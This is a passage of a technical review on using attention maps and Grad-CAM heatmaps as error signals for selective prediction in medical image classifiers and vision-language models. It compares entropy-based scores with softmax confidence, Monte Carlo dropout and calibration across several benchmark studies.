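# Attention Maps as Signals of Model Uncertainty and for Selective Prediction

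## Attention maps, their spread, and the decision to abstain

An attention map shows how a neural network distributed weight across the parts of an input, such as the patches of a chest X-ray or the words of a question. Most current language models and many image models contain attention layers, which compute these weights during every prediction, so obtaining them requires no extra training. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called plotting the weights the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions.

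Some authors use the map to judge whether a prediction is reliable. They take weight concentrated in one spot as a sign that the network found relevant evidence, and weight that scatters or moves each time as a sign that the network is probably guessing and a person should take the case. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) gives a typical version for brain-tumour scans, reporting that in misclassified cases the heat tended to spread over the whole image or miss the lesion. This observation comes from looking at maps, and the paper bases no quantitative claim on them. All eight maps it prints are from confident, correct cases.

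It could still be true. To test it, a researcher needs a specific attention map, a measure of how spread out that map is, and a way to score the decision to abstain.

### From scores to weights

A network with attention layers cuts its input into pieces (words, word fragments or square image patches) and represents each piece as a vector, a list of numbers. The attention layer updates a vector by mixing in information from the others. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) describe the steps in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. The layer derives a key vector and a value vector from each piece. Another vector, the query, represents the information the network needs at that point. A score function compares the query with every key, an alignment function turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

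In the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and the alignment function is softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each $a_i$ is an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. For example, if four patches have scores of 2.83, 0, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 17, 1, 1 and 1. These add up to 20, so the weights are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05.

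Two properties of this formula matter when inferring uncertainty from the attention weights. First, softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all four leaves the weights unchanged. The weights therefore still sum to 1 when a query matches nothing well, and the map can look as sharp as it would after a good match. Second, the weights depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores to 5.67, 0, 0 and 0 raises the leading weight from 0.85 to 0.99, although the patches keep the same order.

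A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head. Each head learns its own transformations of queries, keys and values, so it has its own set of weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each of the six layers in the part of the network that reads the input. That makes 48 sets of weights, each with one row per input position. Anyone who shows a single attention map for a prediction has therefore chosen a layer, a position to read from, and either one head or an average over heads. Averaging can blur two sharp maps into one diffuse map.

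### Three kinds of map

The simplest map consists of raw attention weights. In a classifier, researchers often read them from the class token, an extra position whose final vector feeds the classification step, and lay them out over the patches or words. In the upper layers, each vector already contains a mixture of the whole input, so weight on position 7 no longer means weight on word 7. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and it was right 96% of the time. In the examples they plotted, raw weights were almost even above the third layer whether the answer was right or wrong, so an even map in the upper layers is normal for a model like this.

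Attention rollout is their attempt at a repair. A transformer layer adds its output to its input (the residual connection), so part of every vector passes through unchanged. To account for this, Abnar and Zuidema average the heads of a layer into one matrix $W$ and mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$. Then they multiply the resulting matrices from the first layer up to the last:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_L = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

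Each entry of the product comes from multiplying the weights along each path from one input piece to one position in the top layer, then adding the results.

To check the result, they replaced the words of a sentence one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. The rank correlation between this measure of importance and the final-layer weights was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout helped little with a pretrained language model fine-tuned for sentiment. For that model, they compared the maps with the gradients of the output with respect to the input, and the final-layer correlations were both close to zero, at 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

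Rollout also has limits. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a model of how attention passes information along, which is distinct from exactly how the network's internal vectors evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout is not class-specific, because it estimates what reaches the class token whichever class the model predicts. Most of the errors in Sharma's study fell on the boundary between two tumour types, glioma and meningioma. For a scan on that boundary, rollout yields a single map that cannot separate the evidence for glioma from the evidence for meningioma.

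Grad-CAM does separate them, and it uses no attention weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters and produce a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where some pattern occurs. The recipe starts from the score $y^c$ that the network gives to a class $c$. For each feature map $A^k$, it takes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of the grid and averages these gradients into one number, $\alpha_k^c$, an estimate of how much that feature map counts towards the class. Then it adds up the feature maps with those numbers as weights and sets negative values to zero:

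$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used as examples, the last grid measures 14 by 14, so the overlay is blurry when stretched to the size of the image.

Medical papers often call a heatmap laid over an image an attention map, even when the model has no attention layer. Sharma uses "attention" in the same sentence for Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network and rollout maps of a transformer. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) puts Grad-CAM for a convolutional network under a heading about "Model Attention", and *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) puts it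 under "Visual Attention". "Heatmap" is the safer word for any such overlay. The distinction matters because a result about attention weights in a language model is weak evidence about Grad-CAM on a mammogram, and vice versa.

### A number for spread, and a number for instability

The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy. For weights $a_1, \dots, a_N$ over $N$ places,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \ln a_i$$

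The value is 0 when all the weight is on one place. It reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when the weight is even, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes in defining the measure for models that control robots. Because the maximum grows with the number of places, comparing maps of different sizes takes a normalised form, $H / \ln N$, which runs from 0 to 1. (*When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) applies the same normalisation to a language model's output probabilities.)

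For the four patches above, the large weight contributes $0.85 \times 0.163 = 0.138$ and each small one contributes $0.05 \times 2.996 = 0.150$. The sum is 0.59 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The maximum for four patches is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, so the map has 42% of the maximum entropy. That may be more than readers expect from a map with 85% of its weight in one patch, because most of the entropy comes from the three patches with small weights.

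Normalised entropy also depends on how the map was computed. Suppose those four weights belong to the second patch, which puts 0.85 on the first. After rollout's residual correction, the same row becomes 0.425, 0.525, 0.025 and 0.025, and its normalised entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.64, even before any multiplication across layers. A threshold set on raw weights therefore can't be used for rollout maps. Grad-CAM values don't sum to 1, so they must be divided by their total first, and entropy is undefined for a map in which every value is zero. Such a map is plausible, because the mammography paper reports malignant cases that a network confidently called normal, with no relevant activation anywhere on the map. A warning signal should catch these errors, but entropy can't be calculated if the map is all zeros.

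Entropy ignores location as well: 0.85 on the tumour and 0.85 on a corner of the film give the same value.

Attention entropy is also easy to confuse with predictive entropy, which is the same formula applied to the model's output probabilities. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible answers, while attention entropy measures how widely a layer spreads attention across the input. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) plotted the two against each other for each token in a language model's responses and found only a weak correlation.

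Instability is a separate property, the change in a map between training runs, between models, or between slightly altered versions of one input. Researchers measure it by overlap or by correlation. For overlap, they might mark the ten strongest patches in each of two maps and divide the number common to both sets by the number in either; if six are common to both, the result is 6/14, or 0.43. For correlation, a common choice is Spearman's, which compares the rank order of the patches rather than their exact values. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used it in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* to compare a trained network's heatmaps with those it produced after they had re-initialised its final layer. A map can change between runs without any change in its spread. For example, a map with 0.85 on the first patch in one run and 0.85 on the third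 patch in the next has an entropy of 0.59 both times.

Instability in an attention map can be interpreted in two ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a line of work that requires explanations to be robust: if a small change to the input doesn't change the output, it shouldn't change the explanation either. That literature treats instability as a flaw in the map, while researchers who want a warning signal treat it as evidence against the prediction. The two interpretations can't both be assumed, and only a comparison with actual errors can support the second.

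### Scoring the decision to abstain

In selective prediction, a model answers only when some score passes a threshold and defers the other cases, usually to a person. This reject option dates back at least to the 1950s. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the method rejects enough cases to stay below it with high probability. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method could guarantee a 2% error rate while the model still answered almost 60% of cases, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the model's top five.

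Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe a system with a classifier $m$, a score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$. The system outputs $m(x)$ if $g(x) \geq \tau$ and rejects otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage over all thresholds. The definition doesn't require $g$ to come from the classifier's output, and Traub and colleagues explicitly want evaluation metrics to work for external scores, so negated attention entropy can serve as $g$.

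The usual score is confidence, most simply the highest class probability. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that a network can assign a class a probability near 1 for an input far from anything in its training data. Their alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but this method leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times, takes the average as the prediction and uses the variation as a measure of uncertainty. Sharma used 20 passes per scan and deferred the scans whose averaged class probabilities had the highest entropy. Scores like these are the baselines for any attention signal.

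Imagine ten images, of which a model gets three wrong. Ordered from most to least doubtful by confidence, the wrong ones come 1st, 2nd and 6th. Ordered by attention entropy, they come 1st, 4th and 9th. As the system defers more of the doubtful cases, the errors that remain are these:

| Images the model answers | Errors left, deferring by confidence | Errors left, deferring by attention entropy |
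|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| 9 | 2 (22%) | 2 (22%) |
| 8 | 1 (13%) | 2 (25%) |
| 7 | 1 (14%) | 2 (29%) |
| 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) |
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| 4 | 0 (0%) | 1 (25%) |
| 3 | 0 (0%) | 1 (33%) |
| 2 | 0 (0%) | 1 (50%) |
| 1 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Deferring two images by confidence leaves 1 error among the remaining 8, while deferring two by attention entropy leaves 2. But the two scores tie at 50% and 60% coverage, so a paper that reported only one of those coverages would show no difference.

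AUROC for errors doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong prediction as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Three wrong and seven right images make 21 pairs. Adding up the correctly ordered pairs for each wrong image gives 7 + 7 + 4 = 18 for confidence, an AUROC of 0.86, and 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 for attention entropy, an AUROC of 0.62. With only ten images, this gap could easily be luck, so real studies need hundreds of errors and a confidence interval.

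Researchers disagree about which summary to report. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) prefers AUROC, because a risk-coverage curve also reflects how accurate the model was to begin with, so a more accurate model can have the lower curve even if it is no better at spotting its own errors. Traub and colleagues object that AUROC ignores accuracy, which a user of the whole system does care about. When two scores judge the very same predictions, accuracy is fixed and the dispute mostly falls away. (It comes back with Monte Carlo dropout, since averaging over passes can change the predictions.)

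Traub and colleagues also object to the area under the risk-coverage curve, the most common summary of that curve, because it gives too much weight to errors that the score ranked as safe. In the ten-image example, averaging each column of percentages gives 0.12 for confidence and 0.25 for attention entropy, and the one error that attention entropy ranked 9th accounts for 77% of the 0.25. They propose dividing the number of errors left by the total number of images, including deferred ones. The averages are then 0.09 for confidence and 0.14 for attention entropy, so confidence still does better, but by a smaller margin.

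Calibration is a different virtue from good ranking. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states a probability of 0.7. The common summary is expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

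A model that assigned a confidence of 0.7 to every one of the ten images would have an ECE of exactly zero, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which to defer. Attention entropy may rank the images usefully, but it is not a probability, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone fits a conversion from entropy to error rate on labelled cases. Deferral alone doesn't need that conversion, because it uses only the ranking.

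### Predicting errors, adding to confidence, explaining the output

Papers on heatmaps tend to merge three questions. The first is whether wrong answers come with more spread-out or less stable maps than right ones. The second is whether the map improves error detection when confidence is already used. The third is faithfulness, or how well a map shows what drove the model's output.

The prostate paper conflates faithfulness with error detection. It examined heatmaps for sixteen correctly classified images, the eight cancers and eight normal scans on which the network was most confident. In the cancer cases, the heat lay roughly where a tumour should be. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the network learned clinically relevant features, which is a claim about faithfulness. It also recommends the maps for quick quality checks on individual predictions, which is a claim about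 errors. Sixteen correct cases can't show whether the maps reveal errors. They do show plausibility, the degree to which a map looks right to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

A signal can predict errors and still add nothing to what confidence provides. In the ten-image example, the error that confidence ranked 6th could be the one that attention entropy ranked 9th. The two errors that attention entropy ranked higher would then be the ones confidence had already put at the top, so attention entropy would add nothing despite its AUROC of 0.62. If the error ranked 6th by confidence is instead the one ranked 1st by attention entropy, deferring the top two images by confidence and the top one by attention entropy removes all three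 errors, while deferring the top three by confidence alone leaves one. The AUROC is 0.62 in both cases, so they look the same in a table of separate AUROCs, and many papers report no further comparison.

Some heatmaps nearly repeat the model's confidence by construction. Chapagai and colleagues explain this for convolutional networks that average each feature map and pass the averages through one linear layer. In these networks, Grad-CAM keeps only the positive values of a map whose sum over the image is proportional to the class score minus a constant. For any one class, the sum of the full map therefore ranks cases exactly as the class score does and adds nothing to it. The sum of the Grad-CAM map can rank them differently because it leaves out the negative values. The location of the heat is additional information that might have helped detect errors, so they scored each map by how strongly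 it concentrated on the chest and built an error detector from confidence with and without that score. For detectors fitted at the training hospital, the confidence intervals exclude an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 from adding the score.

A weak correlation between a map's score and confidence shows that the score carries different information, but not that the information is useful, because random noise would also correlate weakly with confidence. For the findings that the networks flagged as present, the chest-concentration score was almost uncorrelated with confidence, yet the gain was negligible.

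Conversely, a score that does not predict errors by itself can still add value when combined with a model's confidence. Suppose the confidence is too high on images from portable scanners, but the error rate is the same for portable and fixed scanners. A score that only identifies the scanner type would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting errors. Combining it with confidence would correct the inflated values and improve the ranking.

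Faithfulness is independent of whether a heatmap helps users or detects errors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heatmap that highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this heatmap, since the nicer-looking maps accompany the right answers. A rule that counted highlighted punctuation would detect every error, including those the classifier made with high confidence. Yet the heatmap would have no connection to how the classifier reached its decisions.

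Conversely, a map can be faithful without helping to decide which images to defer. If an X-ray classifier bases every answer on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, a perfectly faithful map will highlight the marker equally sharply and steadily on right and wrong answers. Its entropy will then have an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting errors. The map would still be very valuable, because anyone who saw a few examples would stop trusting the classifier as a whole.

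The tests for these questions use different data. Error prediction is easier to check than faithfulness, because it takes a list of predictions, a list of which were wrong, and a score for each map. Testing added value also requires confidence scores for the same cases and fresh data on which to compare the two detectors. For faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers or human judgements of the map, since both bias the evaluation towards plausibility. A typical test erases the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Such tests are proxies that can give conflicting results across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

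## Abstaining on low confidence in medical image classifiers

In *Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification*, Ali, Sallow and Hassan combined two kinds of neural network to classify scans as normal, benign or malignant. The system correctly classified 93.16% of 117 test images from BUSI, a public collection. They then used separate validation images to set thresholds on confidence and predictive entropy, and had the system answer only when a scan met these thresholds. It answered 73 of the 117 test images (62.4% coverage) and got 97.26% of those right.

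In counts, the classifier was right on 109 of 117 scans before deferral and 71 of 73 after it. The 44 deferred scans contained 6 of the 8 errors and 38 correct answers. A doctor reviewing them would find an error in about one of every seven.

Deferring 44 scans at random would remove three errors on average, and six or more only about 3% of the time. So the scores probably carried information about errors, but it is hard to tell how much from so few cases. With 2 errors in 73 scans, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to almost 10%, which includes the 6.8% error rate without deferral.

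An attention map would be worth using here only if it caught more than six errors in 44 deferrals, or the same six in fewer deferrals.

### How the main scores work

The simplest score is the highest class probability, also called maximum softmax probability or softmax confidence. The classifier computes it by applying softmax to its raw class scores (logits), so it requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still describes it as the canonical baseline for predicting failures.

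In a two-class task with a cut-off other than 0.5, the confidence score is usually the probability of the predicted class, which may be lower than that of the other class. For example, if a screening system flags pneumonia at a probability of 0.3 or higher, it labels a scan at 0.35 as pneumonia with a confidence of 0.35.

Predictive entropy uses all the class probabilities. Take two breast scans, with probabilities for normal, benign and malignant as follows:

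| | Normal | Benign | Malignant | Highest probability | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Scan B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Scan A is more uncertain when measured by its highest class probability, but scan B is more uncertain when measured by entropy, because B's remaining probability is spread over two classes. The two measures can't disagree when there are only two classes, since entropy then falls steadily as the larger probability rises above 0.5.

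Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by one constant before softmax. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that this leaves the ranking by highest probability unchanged. That is true for two classes, but not always for more. Dividing the logits by 2 changes the highest probability to 0.469 for scan A and 0.464 for scan B, although scan B ranked higher before scaling. Still, the method is meant to correct the probabilities, and there is no general reason to expect it to find more errors.

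Monte Carlo dropout gives several predictions per scan, which can be turned into a score in more than one way. Suppose two passes over one scan give probabilities of malignancy of 0.9 and 0.1, while two passes over another give 0.5 both times. The averaged probability is 0.5 for both scans, so neither its highest class probability nor its entropy can distinguish them. Expected entropy, the average of the entropies of the individual passes, is 0.33 for the first scan and 0.69 for the second. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the expected entropy. It measures how much the passes disagree, and is 0.37 for the first scan and 0 for the second.

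An ensemble replaces the passes with separately trained networks, often of the same design but with different random starting weights. The averages and differences are calculated in the same way. Sadib (2026) uses mutual information as the disagreement score for five networks that classify thyroid nodules on ultrasound. Five networks need about five times as much training and computation per scan as one, which is justified only if error detection improves to match.

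### What the 2022 and 2023 benchmarks found

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* tested for that gain in 2022 by comparing nine scores on six collections: microscope images of colon tissue and kidney cells, slices of abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and the BUSI breast scans. Six of the scores were softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, two other approximations to Bayesian inference (Laplace and SWAG) and a score based on squared class probabilities (DOCTOR). The other three used the network's internal features or an extra network. One of these, TrustScore, compares an image's distance to the nearest training image of another class with its distance to the nearest one of the predicted class.

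Every network in the comparison was trained with dropout, including those that supplied the softmax baseline, so a difference between scores could not simply come from different training. Most results covered five training runs. The benchmark reported AUROC for detecting errors and the share of errors that a score misses when it wrongly flags 20% of the correct predictions.

No score consistently beat softmax confidence across the six collections, and the result held when the study repeated much of the comparison with two other network designs. Ensembles raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.3% on colon tissue and from 90.2% to 92.1% on abdominal CT, but they were not consistently better at identifying the remaining errors. Softmax confidence was useful, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, but it still missed a very high share of errors on most of them.

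In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) deliberately changed the images between training and testing, which this benchmark did not do. A silent failure is a wrong prediction with high confidence, so neither the classifier nor the confidence score gives any warning. They tested four tasks (chest X-rays, skin lesions, fluorescence microscopy and lung nodules on CT) under three kinds of change. They corrupted images with blur, noise or altered brightness, held out clinical sites or microscopy batches from training, and held out variants of a disease.

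They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly an average error rate, so lower is better. With softmax confidence, it rose from 15.3% on familiar chest X-ray data to 23.1% on data from a held-out source. On skin lesions, it rose from 0.5% to 49.3% when the test lesions belonged to subtypes missing from the training data. An average error near 50% on a two-class task is no better than guessing, so much of that rise must come from the classifier's loss of accuracy, which this measure includes.

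Bungert and colleagues concluded that no method beat softmax confidence across the full range of failures. Monte Carlo dropout came closest. Taking the highest probability after averaging the passes gave a lower area than plain softmax confidence in 8 of the 13 settings they reported, the same area in 4 and a higher area in 1. The gains were small, about one percentage point at most. They also depended on details that a hospital can't easily foresee. On chest X-rays, for example, dropout helped when the corruption brightened the image and hurt when the corruption darkened it.

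Later work has not overturned these results. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and reports that careful evaluations rarely found elaborate scores that beat simple ones. It also describes a medical benchmark under distribution shift in which no single score was best in every case. Recent studies have raised a more basic doubt about whether deferral by confidence helps at all for some diseases and models.

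### When deferral removes the wrong patients

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, examined 25 conditions in intensive-care patients, using hospital records and chest X-rays from a public database. For each condition, the model gives a probability that the patient has it. They deferred the predictions with the highest entropy and measured, at each threshold, how well the probabilities for the remaining patients separated the sick from the healthy. (This AUROC is for the condition, not for errors.)

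Their main model, which combines records with X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.739 on all patients but only 0.705 averaged over the thresholds. All five models they compared before trying any remedies showed the same drop. Deferral steadily improved the results for a few conditions, but for others the AUROC stayed near chance.

They attribute the failures to miscalibration that differs by class. Uniform overconfidence would not make errors harder to detect, as the 2022 benchmark had shown in a simulation. It compared two hypothetical models that made identical predictions, but the second had all its confidence values compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. The second model's calibration error was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the first, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors because their confidence values ranked the cases in the same order. When confidence is too high for one class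 and too low for another, that order changes and errors become harder to detect.

Imagine 100 patients, 10 of whom have a rare condition:

| Patients | Of whom sick | Model's probability | Answer | Confidence in the answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 4 | 0.05 | No | 0.95 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.40 | No | 0.60 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |

The model makes 4 errors in 100 cases, all of them patients whose condition it misses. Its correct "yes" answers have low confidence because it rarely gives a high probability to a rare condition. The 16 least confident answers are all correct, so deferring them removes no errors and raises the error rate from 4% to 4.8%. The model then misses every sick patient it still answers for.

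The study's evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than it looks. For the main model, the ordinary calibration error averaged 2.08 percentage points over the 25 conditions, while the class-level error averaged 49.20 for patients with a condition and 8.86 for those without. Lechuga López and colleagues interpret this contrast as a sign of severe hidden miscalibration. However, their formula for estimating the class-level error groups patients by their true label, and a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on that measure. If 10 of 100 patients are sick and the model gives everyone a probability of 0.10, its ordinary calibration error is zero, but its class-level error is 90 points for the sick and 10 for the healthy. Any imperfect model would therefore show some of the gap between 49 and 9 on a rare condition.

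A drop in AUROC after deferral has a similar problem, because it does not establish that the answered cases contain more errors. Suppose a model assigns a 0.05 probability of the condition to 84 patients, 4 of whom are sick, and a 0.50 probability to another 16, 8 of whom are sick. This model is almost perfectly calibrated. Deferring the 16 reduces the error rate from 12% to 4.8%, yet the AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.50 because the remaining patients all have the same predicted probability.

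The study shows that an average over conditions can hide large differences between them. In all three models that combined records and X-rays, conditions with a higher class-level error for sick patients tended to have worse results after deferral. Giving rare positive labels more weight in training raised the main model's average AUROC after deferral from 0.705 to 0.764, although gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. The same change raised the ordinary calibration error from 2.08 to 4.88 points, so a hospital that tuned its system on calibration error alone would have rejected it. A better measure would be the number of sick patients the model misses, for each condition, among the cases it answers.

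### Confidence in vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and generate a text answer. For a multiple-choice question, the closest equivalent of softmax confidence is the probability of the token for the chosen letter. Free-text answers have many tokens, so researchers average the log-probabilities or entropies over them. Researchers also prompt the model to rate its own answer, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree.

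*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such methods on 12 models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions from GMAI-MMBench, a large medical benchmark, divided equally among eight types of image. The probability of the chosen letter needs no repeated sampling, yet it was among the best methods for separating wrong answers from right ones on 11 of the 12 models. The older finding about simple scores therefore also held for a different kind of model. The AUROC of this probability for detecting errors ranged from 0.49, which is no better than chance, to 0.72.

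The type of image affected error detection more than the method did. Fazla and colleagues' most accurate model answered 69% of MRI questions correctly but only 32% of those on tissue slides (histopathology). Its errors were easiest to detect on MRI and hardest on tissue slides, where the AUROC stayed below 0.60 for every method. Deferral therefore worked least well where the model made the most errors. This pattern was common across models, but for one smaller model the correlation between accuracy and the AUROC of the letter probability was negative. Only one of the 12 models was proprietary (GPT-4.1-Mini, from 2025), and none of the 12 answered half of the questions correctly. More accurate models may well give more useful confidence scores.

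Keeping the error rate below a fixed limit is harder than ranking errors. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) asked how many answers a hospital could accept without review if at most 20% of the accepted answers may be wrong. They tested nine confidence scores on five openly available models and three sets of medical questions. Four were hidden-state probes, small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activations. The researchers had trained these probes on questions about everyday photographs.

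The procedure uses questions with known answers from the hospital's own data. It computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers for each candidate threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold with a bound below 20%. The error rate among accepted answers will then be below 20% with 95% probability, provided that future questions resemble those used to set the threshold.

With a single guarantee covering all five models, the best score allowed the hospital to accept 11.5% of the answers on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench, and none on PATH-VQA, a set of questions about pathology images. When the guarantee covered only one model, the hospital could accept between 48% and 55% of the answers from each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE. No model could meet a limit of 5% with any score on any dataset.

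Simpler ways of setting a threshold were unreliable. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 exceeded the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 combinations in which it accepted anything. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate on labelled questions, without a margin for chance, exceeded it in 14 of 36. Thresholds set with the statistical bound exceeded it in 1 of 20.

Coverage was so low because the AUROCs were low. The best were 0.695 on SLAKE and 0.627 and 0.653 on the other two sets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier to predict errors from the question's wording and category labels, without access to the image or the answer. It reached 0.786 on SLAKE and beat the best transferred probe on all three sets, though it was trained on local medical questions and the probes were not. A new signal could therefore outperform confidence by reflecting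 which kinds of question are hard, while giving a hospital little information about the individual image. Studies of attention maps need the same text-only classifier as a control.

Local training also helped the probes. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, using half to retrain a probe and half to set the threshold raised the share of acceptable answers from 6.8% to 37.6%. For a strong single model with only 500 labels, using all the labels to set the threshold often worked better.

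### Errors that confidence misses

Moving a model to a new hospital can break a threshold that worked well at the old one. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) sorts photographs of the retina into nine classes. The study set a confidence threshold for 95% accuracy on validation images and then left it fixed:

| Test images | Coverage | Accuracy among answered images |
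|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 88% | 94.7% |
| JSIEC, an outside collection | 67% | 85.0% |
| RFMiD, an outside collection | 59% | 66.5% |

The system deferred many more of the outside images as its confidence fell, but not nearly enough of them. On RFMiD, a third of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong. Labelled images from the new hospital can be used to correct the threshold, but not the order in which confidence ranks the images. Another signal would be most useful if it identified the errors that pass the threshold.

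Bungert and colleagues looked at what confident errors have in common. In one case, they trained a skin-lesion classifier without images from a particular cancer centre and then tested it on that centre's images. Some malignant lesions there were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and so resembled benign lesions. Their feature vectors lay deep inside the benign group, so the classifier labelled them benign with high confidence. A heatmap from the same network may well be sharp and centred on the lesion. It would help only if the network had relied on something other than the lesion, such as a ruler or a mark on the skin. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to inspect confident failures of chest X-ray classifiers across hospitals, which is a sensible place to look for such cases.

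A different failure occurs when none of the available answers is right. Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, while average uncertainty rarely rose. Softmax is part of the reason, because it must divide all the probability among the available options. Attention weights have the same constraint.

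Attention maps have a more obvious advantage when a model answers without using the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues looked for such cases on GMAI-MMBench by replacing the image with unrelated photographs and recording which answers stayed the same. No trained probe gave these answers significantly lower confidence, and two gave them about two percentage points more. Of the nine scores, only the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true was significantly lower. But the unchanged answers were only 1.71 percentage points less accurate than the others, averaged over four models, so even a signal that identified every answer given without using the image would have improved error detection very little on these questions.

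## Three diagnostic studies that compare heatmaps with errors

To catch errors that confidence scores miss, a heatmap must look different when the model is wrong. Studies of brain tumours, white blood cells and rectal cancer compare heatmaps with errors, but the quality of their evidence varies widely. The brain tumour study relies on a visual impression of the maps. The blood-cell study reports a very large gap in map entropy between right and wrong answers. In the rectal cancer study, physicians judged whether the maps made clinical sense, and their judgements did not improve an existing uncertainty score.

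### Brain tumour scans: a working deferral rule and unmeasured maps

Sharma trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) five times each to sort MRI images into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. Average accuracy on 1,112 test images was 96.4% for ResNet-50 and 96.2% for the transformer. Both models reached 98.0% accuracy on the images that remained after deferring the 5% with the highest predictive entropy under Monte Carlo dropout.

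In an average run, the transformer got about 43 images wrong and ResNet-50 about 40. The roughly 56 deferred images contained about half of these errors (21 and 19), whereas the same number of randomly chosen images would have contained about two. That left about 21 errors per run among the images the system answered, and a heatmap would be useful only if it could be used to detect some of those.

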